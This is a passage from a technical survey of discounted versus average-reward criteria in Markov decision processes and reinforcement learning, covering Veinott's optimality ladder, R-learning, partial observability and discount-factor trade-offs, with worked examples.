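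This also explains why the worse policy could have the higher differential value. Its advantage in that term is fixed at 1.2, while the better policy's advantage in the first term is 0.2/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In a unichain problem the first term is the same from every starting state, so if two policies have different average rewards, the one with the higher average has the higher discounted value from every state once γ is close enough to 1. This holds even for an agent that can represent only a few policies. When the averages are equal, the better policy can still depend on the starting state, because differential values vary from state to state. An agent with a restricted set of policies may therefore have none that is best from every state.

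### Veinott's ladder of criteria

The vanishing term has a structure of its own. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to γ. For small enough ρ,

$$v_\pi^\gamma = (1+\rho)\left[\frac{\bar r}{\rho} + \tilde v_\pi + \rho\, w_1 + \rho^2 w_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, credits this full expansion to Miller and Veinott and gives a rule for computing each coefficient from the one before it. The rule uses each state's differential value as the reward in that state, computes the differential values of those rewards, and reverses their sign to get w₁. Applying the same steps to w₁ gives w₂, and so on.

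The first of these coefficients, w₁, reflects delay. Suppose an agent can collect its only reward, a bonus of 1, either on the next step or three steps after that. The average reward is 0 and the differential value is 1 in both cases, but w₁ is −1 for the early bonus and −4 for the late one.

In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned the expansion into a series of criteria, one for each whole number n from −1 upwards. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every state and every rival policy π,

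$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1}\; (1-\gamma)^{-n}\left[v_{\pi^*}^\gamma(s) - v_\pi^\gamma(s)\right] \ge 0.$$

The criterion uses a lower limit (lim inf) because the expression may not converge when the rival policy changes its rule over time. At n = −1, the factor is 1 − γ, so only the difference in average reward remains as γ approaches 1. At n = 0, the factor is 1, so a difference in differential value also counts if the average rewards are equal. At n = 1, dividing by 1 − γ magnifies the gap enough for w₁ to matter as well. Each increase in n adds a coefficient that can break the remaining ties.

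| Order n | Usual name | What ranks the policies |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Average-reward, or gain, optimality | Average reward |
| 0 | Bias optimality | Average reward, then differential value |
| 1, 2, 3, … | Higher-order optimality | The same, then w₁, w₂, w₃, … |
| Every n | Blackwell optimality | All the coefficients, in order |

The terminology is untidy. Blackwell called a policy of order 0 "nearly optimal", and some later authors call it 1-optimal.

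A policy that is optimal at one order is also optimal at every lower order, so the set of optimal policies can only shrink as n rises. Veinott proved that it stops shrinking once n reaches the number of states. Sladký's argument uses the fact that a problem with k states has at most k linearly independent lists of coefficients. Later coefficients are combinations of earlier ones, so they cannot break a tie that the earlier ones leave. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that far fewer orders are enough when the rewards are whole numbers and the probabilities are fractions. The number of orders needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of states, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the largest reward.

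The delayed bonus shows that some time preference remains in the limit. The early and late bonuses tie at order 0, but only the early one is Blackwell-optimal, because 1 is greater than γ³ at every γ below 1. Under Ramsey's principle of equal treatment, the two are equally good, so an owner who holds that principle strictly should stop at bias optimality. The time preference is very weak, though, since it matters only when the average reward and the differential value are both tied.

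### Two alternating streams

An example in Jonsson shows how much can depend on the order of the criterion. He adapted it from Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. An agent makes one choice, at the start. Its first option produces the rewards

$$2,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0,\ 2,\ \ldots$$

and its second produces

$$c,\ 2,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0,\ \ldots$$

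After the first step, both options lead into the same cycle of 2 and 0, and the agent's actions make no difference. The only question is how large c must be for the second option to be better.

Both streams have an average reward of 1, whatever c is. Even if c were a million, an agent that maximised average reward could take the 2. An owner who cares only about average reward has to accept this, but most real warehouse owners would not.

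One alternative is to compare running totals. A policy is overtaking optimal if its total eventually stays level with or ahead of every other policy's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Here the first stream's lead over the second is 2 − c after one step, −c after two, 2 − c after three, and so on. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so this three-state problem has no overtaking optimal policy.

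Flesch and colleagues study a weaker condition, which a policy meets if no other policy has a strictly higher total reward at every sufficiently long horizon. They prove that every problem without randomness has such a policy, but some problems with random transitions have none. The condition also rules out far fewer policies. Both alternating streams meet it when c is between 0 and 2. In another of their examples, the agent can either receive zero reward forever or go round a loop with rewards of +1 and then -1. Receiving zero forever meets the condition because the loop's total reward returns to zero every second step, but only going round the loop is Blackwell-optimal.

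Discounting always gives an answer for the alternating streams. The first stream is worth 2/(1 − γ²) and the second c + 2γ/(1 − γ²). Subtracting,

$$\frac{2 - 2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} - c = \frac{2}{1+\gamma} - c,$$

so the first stream is better exactly when c is below 2/(1 + γ). This dividing line falls from 2 at γ = 0 towards 1 as γ approaches 1, but never reaches 1. If c is 1 or less, the first stream is better at every discount factor. If c is 2 or more, the second is at least as good at every discount factor. In between, the answer depends on γ. For c = 1.5 the two are equal when 1 + γ = 4/3, so the first stream is better below γ = 1/3 and the second is better above it.

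Blackwell optimality removes that dependence. The first stream is Blackwell-optimal if c is at most 1, and the second if c is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because the second stream is c followed by the first stream. Receiving c first delays the first stream by one step, which loses one step's average income, or 1, so the delay is worthwhile if c is greater than 1.

### The same answer without a discount factor

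In 1966, Veinott had proposed settling such cases by averaging the lead over many horizons, rather than requiring one total to stay ahead. A policy is average-overtaking optimal if the long-run mean of its lead over any rival is never negative. For the alternating streams, the lead is 2 − c half of the time and −c the other half, so its mean is 1 − c. The first stream is better if c is below 1, the second is better if c is above 1, and they tie if c is 1.

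| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Tie | Neither | First | First |
| 1 | Tie | Neither | Tie | First |
| 1.5 | Tie | Neither | Second | Second |
| 3 | Tie | Second | Second | Second |

The two right-hand columns differ only at c = 1, where the first stream's discounted lead is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This lead is positive at every γ < 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so a higher coefficient has to break the tie.

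Denardo and Miller (1968) proved Veinott's conjecture that a finite problem always has an average-overtaking optimal policy whose action depends only on the current state. Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, showed that in finite problems the average-overtaking optimal policies are exactly the policies of order 0 in Veinott's hierarchy. Sladký extended the equivalence to the higher orders, using criteria defined without a discount factor. Average overtaking adds up the running totals of reward, the next criterion adds up those sums, and so on.

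Defenders of discounting can argue that its limit as γ approaches 1 corrects a serious fault in average reward without requiring anyone to choose γ. Critics can accept this and reply that, by Lippman's result, averaging the running totals gives the same policies without discounting. Jonsson later found axioms that lead to the same criterion. None of this supports a fixed γ such as 0.99 as the owner's goal. For the alternating streams with c = 1.004, an agent that uses 0.99 chooses the first stream, although the second is Blackwell-optimal.

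The limit ranks policies by a list of numbers, starting with average reward, rather than by a single score to maximise. Differential value decides among policies that tie on average reward, but no gain in differential value can make up for a lower average.

### Finding the policy

Blackwell proved that Blackwell-optimal policies exist, but he gave a method for finding only nearly optimal ones, and only in special cases. In 1966 Veinott gave a general method for finding nearly optimal policies, and he and Miller later found one for Blackwell-optimal policies. Sladký describes a procedure of the latter kind, which starts with any deterministic policy and computes its coefficients. In each state, it searches for an action that improves the first coefficient it changes. Switching to such actions raises the discounted value for every γ close enough to 1, so the procedure can never return to a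 policy it has left. Since there are finitely many policies, it must eventually stop at a Blackwell-optimal one.

Finding a bias-optimal policy takes much less work. Denardo (1970) reduced the task to three ordinary decision problems, solved in sequence by standard methods. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Chains*, O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) gave a similar reduction for every order, with three subproblems for each successive order. The running time of their method grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Even so, when Grand-Clément and Petrik wrote in 2023, they knew of no publicly available implementation of any method for finding Blackwell-optimal policies.

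Discounting can also be a tool in these calculations. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) seeks policies that come close to bias optimality. It subtracts an estimate of the best average reward from the rewards, then solves a discounted problem with a large γ to approximate the best differential values. The owner's goal contains no discount factor, and γ affects only the accuracy of the approximation.

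An engineer might skip the ladder and solve one discounted problem with a very high γ. This works if γ is above the problem's Blackwell threshold, the point beyond which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. For the alternating streams with c between 1 and 2, the threshold is 2/c − 1. It is 0.333 when c is 1.5, 0.980 when c is 1.01 and 0.998 when c is 1.001. The threshold approaches 1 as c approaches 1, so no single γ below 1 is high enough for every c in this range.

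## The first objections in reinforcement learning, 1993 to 1996

Early reinforcement learning researchers adopted the fixed discount factor from operations research, but very few adopted the undiscounted criteria developed alongside it. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 Cambridge thesis. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he then wrote two papers with Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton explaining how Barto and Sutton's learning methods related to Markov decision processes and dynamic programming, the standard techniques for solving them.

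Discounting suited this project because it kept the values of endless tasks finite and guaranteed that an optimal policy exists. It also helps learning converge. In the Q-learning update, an error of 1 in the next state's estimated value adds an error of only γ to the current state's target, so errors shrink as they pass from state to state.

Singh (1994) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* that researchers had studied the discounted sum "almost exclusively". The main dissenter was Anton Schwartz, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (1993), he asked whether the field discounted "out of desire or necessity". He argued that nobody wanted discounting, and he offered an algorithm to show that it was unnecessary.

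### R-learning

Schwartz called the algorithm R-learning. Schwartz (1993), in *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*, a shorter paper for cognitive scientists, sets out the steps. The agent keeps a table of action values, as in Q-learning, and one extra number, an estimate r̂ of its average reward. Everything starts at zero. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in state S′, the agent adjusts the action value:

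$$\tilde Q(S,A) \leftarrow \tilde Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[R - \hat r + \max_a \tilde Q(S',a) - \tilde Q(S,A)\right].$$

This is the Q-learning update with γ removed and the average subtracted from the reward. If A was the action with the highest estimate, the agent also adjusts the average:

$$\hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \beta\left[R + \max_a \tilde Q(S',a) - \max_a \tilde Q(S,a) - \hat r\right].$$

The agent skips this second update after an exploratory action, because the estimate is meant to reflect the reward its policy earns, and exploratory actions usually earn less.

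The second update adds the change in state value to the reward, because a step with no reward may still bring the agent closer to one. In the two-loop problem, if the agent always goes right, the five states of the right loop have differential values of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Each of the first four steps gives no reward but raises the value by 0.4. The last step gives a reward of 2 and returns the agent from 0.8 to −0.8, a drop of 1.6, so its total is also 0.4. Every step's total therefore equals the true average reward. Going left from state 0 would give a reward of 1 but lead to a state with a value of −2.4, which is 1.6 lower than state 0's, for a total of −0.6. That is 1 less than the total for going right, which matches the difference between the two loops' rewards.

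Schwartz called this sum of reward and change in value "amortized reward". Once the values are accurate, an agent can choose well by comparing amortized rewards one step at a time.

Schwartz uses Q-learning to explain why the method can do without γ. If rewards are positive on average, Q-values grow until the shrinking effect of γ balances the incoming rewards. Subtracting the average from every reward stops this growth, so γ is no longer needed to limit it.

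### Schwartz's reasons

One of Schwartz's objections was to maximizing discounted return as a goal. In his example, an agent on "Earth" chooses between action A, which leads to "Heaven", and action B, which gives an immediate reward of 1,000 but leads to "Hell". He considered A obviously right, but B has the higher discounted value whenever γ is below about 0.998. That threshold corresponds to Heaven giving 2 more reward per step than Hell, because 2γ/(1 − γ) equals 1,000 when γ is 500/501.

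The example persuades only someone who already wants A. It also falls outside the problems that R-learning was built for, because Schwartz assumed that each policy has the same average reward from every starting state. That assumption is false if an agent in Hell can never leave.

His other complaints were about learning. One, which he called indifference, was that the discounted values of good and bad choices can be so close that an agent struggles to tell them apart. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 50 once every 50 steps and has just received one, the value of its state at γ = 0.9 is about 0.29, and wasting a step lowers that value by only 0.03. R-learning subtracts the average reward at every step, so a wasted step lowers the value by 1.

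Raising γ to 0.99 increases the loss from the wasted step to 0.77, but it causes a problem that Schwartz called ramping. The discounted values now average 1/(1 − γ), or 100, and an agent that starts with estimates of zero needs a long time to reach them. Estimates for the states and actions that the agent visits more often rise sooner, so for a while the differences between estimates reflect how often the agent has updated them.

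Some researchers had dealt with indifference by giving a negative reward to every action that achieved nothing. Schwartz regarded this as doing by hand what R-learning does automatically. To choose the right penalty, a designer would need to know in advance how much reward the best policy yields, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

He noted a further advantage for agents that share parameters between states. Differential values rise in equal steps along a path to a reward, as in the right loop, whereas discounted values rise exponentially. A simple function approximator can fit a straight line more easily than an exponential curve.

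Schwartz allowed for discounting where the process may actually stop. If the environment has a constant risk 1 − γ of stopping, R-learning's update becomes the Q-learning update for the same problem without that risk.

### R-learning in experiments

Schwartz first compared R-learning with Q-learning in a 50-state task with distant rewards, adding 1 or −1 at random to each reward. Both agents took a random action 5 percent of the time, and he averaged the results over 50 runs. With γ = 0.9 and a fixed step size, Q-learning never settled on values that prescribed the best policy. When he then added 100 to every reward, R-learning stalled while its estimate of the average reward climbed from 0 to 101.

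In the second experiment, he used two cycles of different lengths, with a choice only at the state where they meet. The longer cycle gave more reward per step. R-learning improved about seven times as fast as Q-learning at γ = 0.99, and more than forty times as fast at γ = 0.999. Q-learning's estimates for the shorter cycle rose sooner, so the worse choice looked better during much of the learning.

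These results support the complaint about ramping, but they come from tiny tasks, one of which Schwartz chose to show the fault. They also concern learning speed. A Q-learner with γ = 0.99 was moving toward the right policy in the two-cycle task, and someone who really wanted a discounted sum could accept all of these results and look for a faster way to maximise it.

Sridhar Mahadevan gave R-learning harder tests, and the early results favoured Q-learning. *To Discount or Not to Discount in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1994) compared the two methods on a simulated robot that had to find and push boxes. Q-learning did better, even when Mahadevan scored both by undiscounted reward. The size of the gap depended on how the robot explored. R-learning did worst with Boltzmann exploration, in which the robot tries every action but favours those with higher estimated values. It did much better,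 though still not as well as Q-learning, when the robot took the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and otherwise chose at random, or when the robot favoured actions it had not tried recently.

Mahadevan returned to the question in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1996), again comparing R-learning with Q-learning. He tested them in two environments, a grid world with random transitions and the simulated robot, and varied the step sizes and the amount and kind of exploration. R-learning was very sensitive to exploration and could fall into a limit cycle, in which the agent keeps repeating a poor loop. But with careful tuning, it outperformed Q-learning in both environments.

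The two updates make such traps possible. Suppose an agent is circling through states that give no reward. Each step lowers the values around the circle by an amount proportional to r̂, which should eventually make some other action look better. But the circling also pulls r̂ towards zero, and once it gets there the values stop falling. If the way out still looks worse, the agent can escape only by exploring. A Q-learner on the same circle keeps multiplying its values by γ, so they shrink towards zero and any exit with a positive estimate must eventually look better. The discount factor therefore helps the agent escape, a benefit unrelated to any preference about when rewards arrive.

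The 1996 result therefore shows that R-learning can win after fine-tuning, but not that it would win on a new task without it. Schwartz had promoted R-learning as a way to avoid tuning γ for each new task, but the method has a second step size to tune and also needs the right exploration. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) still list the two step sizes as a known weakness in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, which extends R-learning to actions of varying duration.

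Mahadevan also used Veinott's hierarchy of optimality criteria to classify the average-reward algorithms then available. Several could provably find policies with the highest average reward, but none could reliably pick out the bias-optimal policies among them.

R-learning and Singh's 1994 algorithm are the earliest of their kind that Wan and colleagues know of, and they note that neither came with a proof of convergence. *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, part of a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, reports that R-learning seemed to have trouble converging on some problems. Several researchers preferred it anyway, because average reward was closer to what they wanted to maximise.

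*Auto-Exploratory Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Ok and Tadepalli, 1996) introduced H-learning, which builds a model of the environment as it goes, and tested it on a simulated robot scheduling task. A version that automatically sought out unexplored states performed better than the original did with random, recency-based or counter-based exploration.

### States that look the same

Schwartz and Mahadevan gave their agents a separate table entry for each observable state. A different objection concerned agents that cannot tell some states apart.

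Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied agents that receive an observation instead of the state. In their examples, each observation is a label for a group of states. The agent has no memory, so its policy gives one set of action probabilities for each observation, which it must use in every state with that label. An agent with perfect sensors has the same limitation if its parameters are the same in two states.

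Their simplest example has two states that produce the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent that sees the state can receive R on every step. A deterministic agent that cannot see the state must always take the same action, so it receives R at most once and −R on every step after that. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability on every step receives 0 on average.

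With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the sighted agent's value is 10. The best deterministic policy without sight is worth 1 − 9 = −8, and the coin is worth 0. In general the coin's advantage is

$$0 - \left(R - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{R(2\gamma - 1)}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive when γ is above 0.5 and grows without limit as R grows. So a random policy can beat every deterministic one by any margin, which never happens when the agent sees the state. An agent that simply alternated the two actions would do better still, with a value of at least 8, but it would have to remember which action came last.

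This part of the result does not favour either criterion. By average reward, too, the coin's 0 beats the deterministic agent's −R.

Singh and colleagues showed that there may be no best policy at all, which is the result that matters for discounting. Their example has four states, two of which look alike, and rewards of 100 and −100. The agent has a choice only in the two states that look alike. Always taking action A there maximizes the value of one of these states, but always taking B maximizes the value of the other, so no choice of probabilities for A and B maximizes both.

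### An illustration with two alternating states

A made-up example has simpler numbers. The environment alternates between states 1 and 2 whatever the agent does. Action a gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while action b gives 0 in state 1 and 1.2 in state 2. The agent must choose the same action in both states.

Suppose it chooses a with probability p. It then expects p in state 1 and 1.2(1 − p) in state 2, so

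$$v(1) = \frac{p + 1.2\gamma(1-p)}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad v(2) = \frac{1.2(1-p) + \gamma p}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

At γ = 0.5 these become 0.8 + 0.533p and 1.6 − 0.933p. Increasing p raises the value of state 1 and lowers the value of state 2.

| Policy | Value from state 1, γ = 0.5 | Value from state 2, γ = 0.5 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin | 1.067 | 1.133 | 0.55 |
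| Always b | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Sees the state: a in 1, b in 2 | 2.133 | 2.267 | 1.1 |

Of any two policies that the agent can represent, each is better than the other from one of the two states, so none is best from both. As the theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus guarantees, some policy does better than all of these from both states. It is the one in the last row, which this agent cannot represent.

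The disagreement occurs only when γ is below 5/6. The coefficient of p in v(1) is proportional to 1 − 1.2γ, which is positive only below that threshold. The coefficient in v(2) is proportional to γ − 1.2, which is always negative. When γ is above 5/6, always choosing b is therefore best from both states. At γ = 0.9, the value of always choosing b is 5.68 from state 1 and 6.32 from state 2, compared with 5.26 and 4.74 for always choosing a.

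A high discount factor works here because b has the higher average reward. If b's reward in state 2 were 1 instead of 1.2, every policy would average 0.5, and the ranking of policies would differ between the two states at every γ below 1.

### The objective they proposed

Changing a policy changes both the value of each state and how often the agent is in it. Singh and colleagues therefore defined the value of an observation as the average value of the states that produce it, weighted by how much time the agent spends in each under the policy. They suggested scoring a whole policy by a weighted sum of these observation values, and considered two sets of weights.

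Weighting each observation by the probability of starting there gives the start-state objective. They rejected it in a sentence, because it gives the starting observation too much attention in a task that goes on forever. Weighting each observation by how often the policy encounters it gives

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Under a policy's stationary distribution, every future reward has an expected value of r̄, the policy's average reward, so the expected discounted sum is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so γ cannot affect the ranking, and maximising the discounted sum means maximising average reward.

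The illustration is consistent with this. The agent spends half its time in each state, so at γ = 0.5 always choosing a scores (1.333 + 0.667)/2 = 1 and always choosing b scores 1.2. These scores are the average rewards, 0.5 and 0.6, divided by 1 − γ = 0.5.

Singh and colleagues concluded that researchers should use average reward for problems with hidden states. Their examples do show that "best from every state" can fail to pick out a policy. They don't show that a discounted score is impossible, because the rejected start-state objective also ranks every pair of policies. In the illustration, it favours always choosing a if the probability of starting in state 1 is above 7/11, and always choosing b if it is below. An owner who knows where the agent will start, and really does prefer early rewards, might want exactly that. (In 2019 Naik and colleagues cited the 1994 examples in a general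 argument against discounting with function approximation.)

The proposal is limited by its assumption that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, which makes the average independent of the starting state. Singh and colleagues also admitted that their definition of a best policy was somewhat arbitrary, since they excluded policies with memory only to save computation.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding even the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Singh and colleagues showed that Q-learning is a poor way to look for one. If the agent explores in a fixed way, its estimates settle, but on values that depend on how often that exploration took it to each hidden state. Q-learning also looks for a deterministic policy, although the best memoryless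 policy may be random.

The same researchers soon published a method that seeks only a local maximum of the average reward, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994). The method estimates how much better or worse than usual each action turns out after each observation, then shifts the policy's probabilities slightly towards the better actions. They proved that a small enough shift raises the average reward whenever some action looks better than the current mixture. The process ends at a policy that no small change of this kind can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

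Their method uses a discount factor, γ, even though their goal has none. To estimate differential values from a single endless run, the agent discounts the deviations from its average reward and raises γ towards 1 as observations accumulate. One schedule that they proved safe sets γ to 1 − K^(−1/4), where K is the number of times the agent has made the observation. This gives 0.9 after 10,000 occurrences and 0.99 after 100 million, although they note that much faster schedules are possible. If γ is set to 1 from the beginning, the estimates fail to converge.

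## The discount factor as a tuning parameter, 2001 to 2024

Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan wanted a high average reward, and they discounted only because their estimates would not converge otherwise. Many later researchers have likewise used γ as a setting they can change to make learning easier. They have also worked out many of the benefits and drawbacks of a lower γ.

### Noise and bias in a gradient estimate

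Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, studied an agent whose policy has adjustable parameters. The agent estimates the gradient of its average reward, which is how much the average would change with a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average. To estimate the gradient, it has to work out which earlier actions contributed to each reward.

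The agent keeps a running record z, with one number per parameter. After taking action A, it updates the record:

$$z \leftarrow \gamma z + \nabla \log \pi(A).$$

The new term is the change in the parameters that would make A more likely. The agent then multiplies z by the reward it receives, and its gradient estimate is the mean of these products over a long run. Since the agent multiplies the old value of z by γ on every step, an action gets full credit for the next reward, γ of the credit for the one after that, and so on.

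Discounting biases the gradient estimate in the two-loop problem. If the agent goes right with probability p, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.2p, so the true gradient with respect to p is 0.2. The agent is at state 0 on one step in five, and the credit for going right there exceeds the credit for going left by 2γ⁴ − 1, so the estimate converges to (2γ⁴ − 1)/5. This is 0.184 at γ = 0.99 and 0.062 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8 it is −0.036, which has the wrong sign and would steer the agent into the worse loop.

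A γ of 0.9999 would remove nearly all of this bias, but it would also give each action credit for thousands of later rewards that it hardly affected. These contributions cancel out over a long enough run, but in a short one they are noise. Baxter and Bartlett put the variance of the estimate at roughly 1/(1 − γ). (A companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), gives the steeper rate of 1/(1 − γ)².)

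How high γ needs to be depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes before the agent's starting state no longer affects where it is likely to be. Baxter and Bartlett measure mixing by λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the policy's table of transition probabilities. The influence of the starting state shrinks by about |λ₂| per step, so it lasts for around 10 steps if |λ₂| is 0.9 and around 100 if it is 0.99. They proved that the error in the direction of the gradient is at most a constant times

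$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma|\lambda_2|}.$$

The constant depends on the rewards and the policy, but not on γ. The theorem assumes that the policy has a single stationary distribution and that its eigenvalues are all different.

| Discount factor | Bias factor, mixing in about 10 steps | Bias factor, mixing in about 100 steps | 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 100 |
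| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1,000 |

As a rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ) should exceed the mixing time, and raising γ much further mostly adds noise. The rule can be stricter than necessary. In the two-loop problem, the agent returns to state 0 on every fifth step, so it never mixes and the theorem doesn't apply, yet the estimate at γ = 0.99 is close to the truth.

Changing a policy changes both what the agent does in each state and which states it visits. Baxter and Bartlett split the exact gradient into two parts. Their method is biased because it estimates only the part that treats the agent's current distribution over states as fixed. The omitted part shrinks as γ approaches 1. At a lower γ, the agent is in effect improving a start-state objective whose starting distribution is its current state distribution, which shifts whenever the policy changes.

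Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate a similar trade-off in Q-learning, where a higher γ slowed convergence and a lower one led to policies with a lower average reward.

### Kakade's bound

Also in 2001, Sham Kakade published a bound on how much average reward an agent gives up by maximising discounted value instead. The argument is short. Let π_γ be the best discounted policy and π* the policy with the highest average reward. By definition, π_γ has at least as high a discounted value as π* from every state. Now average both sides over the states, weighting each state by the share of time that π_γ spends there, and multiply by 1 − γ. By the identity that Singh and colleagues used in 1994, the left-hand side becomes the average reward of π_γ. The right-hand side is what π* earns from those same starting states, with early rewards counting more. It can differ from π*'s average reward only because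 π* takes time to settle into its own stationary distribution. Hence

$$\bar r(\pi^*) - \bar r(\pi_\gamma) \;\le\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma|\lambda_2|},$$

where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of π*, and c depends on the size of the rewards and on π*'s transition probabilities. As in Baxter and Bartlett's theorem, this form assumes distinct eigenvalues. Only the best policy has to mix quickly, so it doesn't matter if some bad policy wanders for a million steps before settling down.

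The bound also assumes that one policy is best from every state. This is true for a tabular agent, but an agent that shares parameters between states may have no such policy. If it maximises the discounted start-state objective instead, a similar bound holds, because the discounted score of a policy that mixes quickly, multiplied by 1 − γ, is close to its average reward. But this argument requires both the policy with the best discounted score and the policy with the highest average reward to mix quickly, and the approximation errors for the two policies add up.

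An engineer who wants to use such a bound has to know something about the problem in advance. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) gives an explicit rule for an agent that learns from sampled transitions. To come within ε of the best average reward, set

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{12H},$$

where H is the gap between the highest and lowest differential values under the best policy, or any upper bound on that gap. In the two-loop problem H is 3.2, so the rule gives about 0.997 for ε = 0.1. An agent that knew the problem exactly could use any γ above 0.841.

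Mixing times are usually unknown, which is also a problem for average-reward algorithms. According to *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019), existing average-reward algorithms with guarantees needed an upper bound on the mixing time as an input. In 2024 Jin, Blanchet and colleagues avoided this requirement with a form of discounted Q-learning that adjusts γ as it learns, so that its target gradually approaches the average reward. Hong, Chae and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs*, also use a discounted problem to optimize average reward. They point out that it is harder to design algorithms for the average-reward equations because errors don't shrink at each step as they do under discounting.

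### The constant feature

A discounted method with a high γ might be a poor stand-in for an average-reward method. Schwartz had reported that Q-learning slowed badly as γ rose. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, suggested that much of the advantage others had observed for average-reward learning came from an avoidable choice of scale.

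They compared two versions of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy by moving each state's estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. Both versions represent values as a weighted sum of features, so states share parameters. The average-reward version also keeps a separate estimate of the average reward. The discounted version has an extra feature equal to C in every state, because discounted values contain a large constant part, r̄/(1 − γ), that the other features may be unable to represent.

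Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that as γ approaches 1, discounted and average-reward temporal-difference learning settle on the same differences in estimated value between states, and only these differences matter for choosing actions. In the discounted version, 1 − γ times the mean estimated value exactly equals the average reward. The proof assumes that the policy keeps returning to every state and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. It holds for any nonzero value C of the constant feature, but C strongly affects how fast the agent learns.

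A problem with a single state and a reward of 1 on every step shows why. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 100. If the agent's estimate is V = Cw, where w is the weight it learns, then each update with step size α changes V by

$$\alpha C^2 (1 - 0.01V).$$

With C = 1, the agent closes 1 percent of α of the remaining gap on each step. An average-reward learner with the same step size closes a full α of its gap, which is 100 times as fast. With C = 10, the two learn at the same speed. (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's own formula makes C grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but it counts the feature once where the update multiplies by it twice. The square root of 1/(1 − γ) is enough.)

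Schwartz called this effect ramping, and rescaling one feature can remove much of it. Later researchers removed the constant part directly by subtracting the average reward before discounting, a method they called reward centering.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concluded that the choice between the two versions is "of little consequence" if the engineer scales the constant feature carefully. They still saw a case for average reward, since it avoids an unnecessary discount factor and the risk of getting the scale wrong. They ran no experiments, and their proof covers only an agent that evaluates a fixed policy. They conjectured that the result extends to an agent that changes its policy as it learns.

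### Learning from little data

Planning with a lower γ than the goal specifies reduces noise but departs from that goal. Even so, it can sometimes help an agent do better on the original goal.

Suppose an owner scores an agent at γ = 0.99. The agent must choose between actions A and B, which have the same chance of leading to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, rather than a bad state that gives none. Action A also gives an extra reward of 0.1 immediately, so it is better. But the agent has to estimate the probabilities from a small sample, and it overestimates B's chance of reaching the good state by one percentage point. At γ = 0.99 the good state is worth 100, so this error adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 to B's estimated value, and the agent wrongly picks B. If it plans at γ = 0.9, the same error adds only 0.09, and the agent correctly picks A.

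Jiang and co-authors made the general point in 2015, for agents that plan with a model learned from limited data. They distinguish the guidance discount factor, which is the γ used in planning, from the evaluation discount factor, which defines the score. According to *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their view is that a lower guidance factor limits the set of policies that could turn out to be optimal. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so errors about where actions lead cannot affect the plan.

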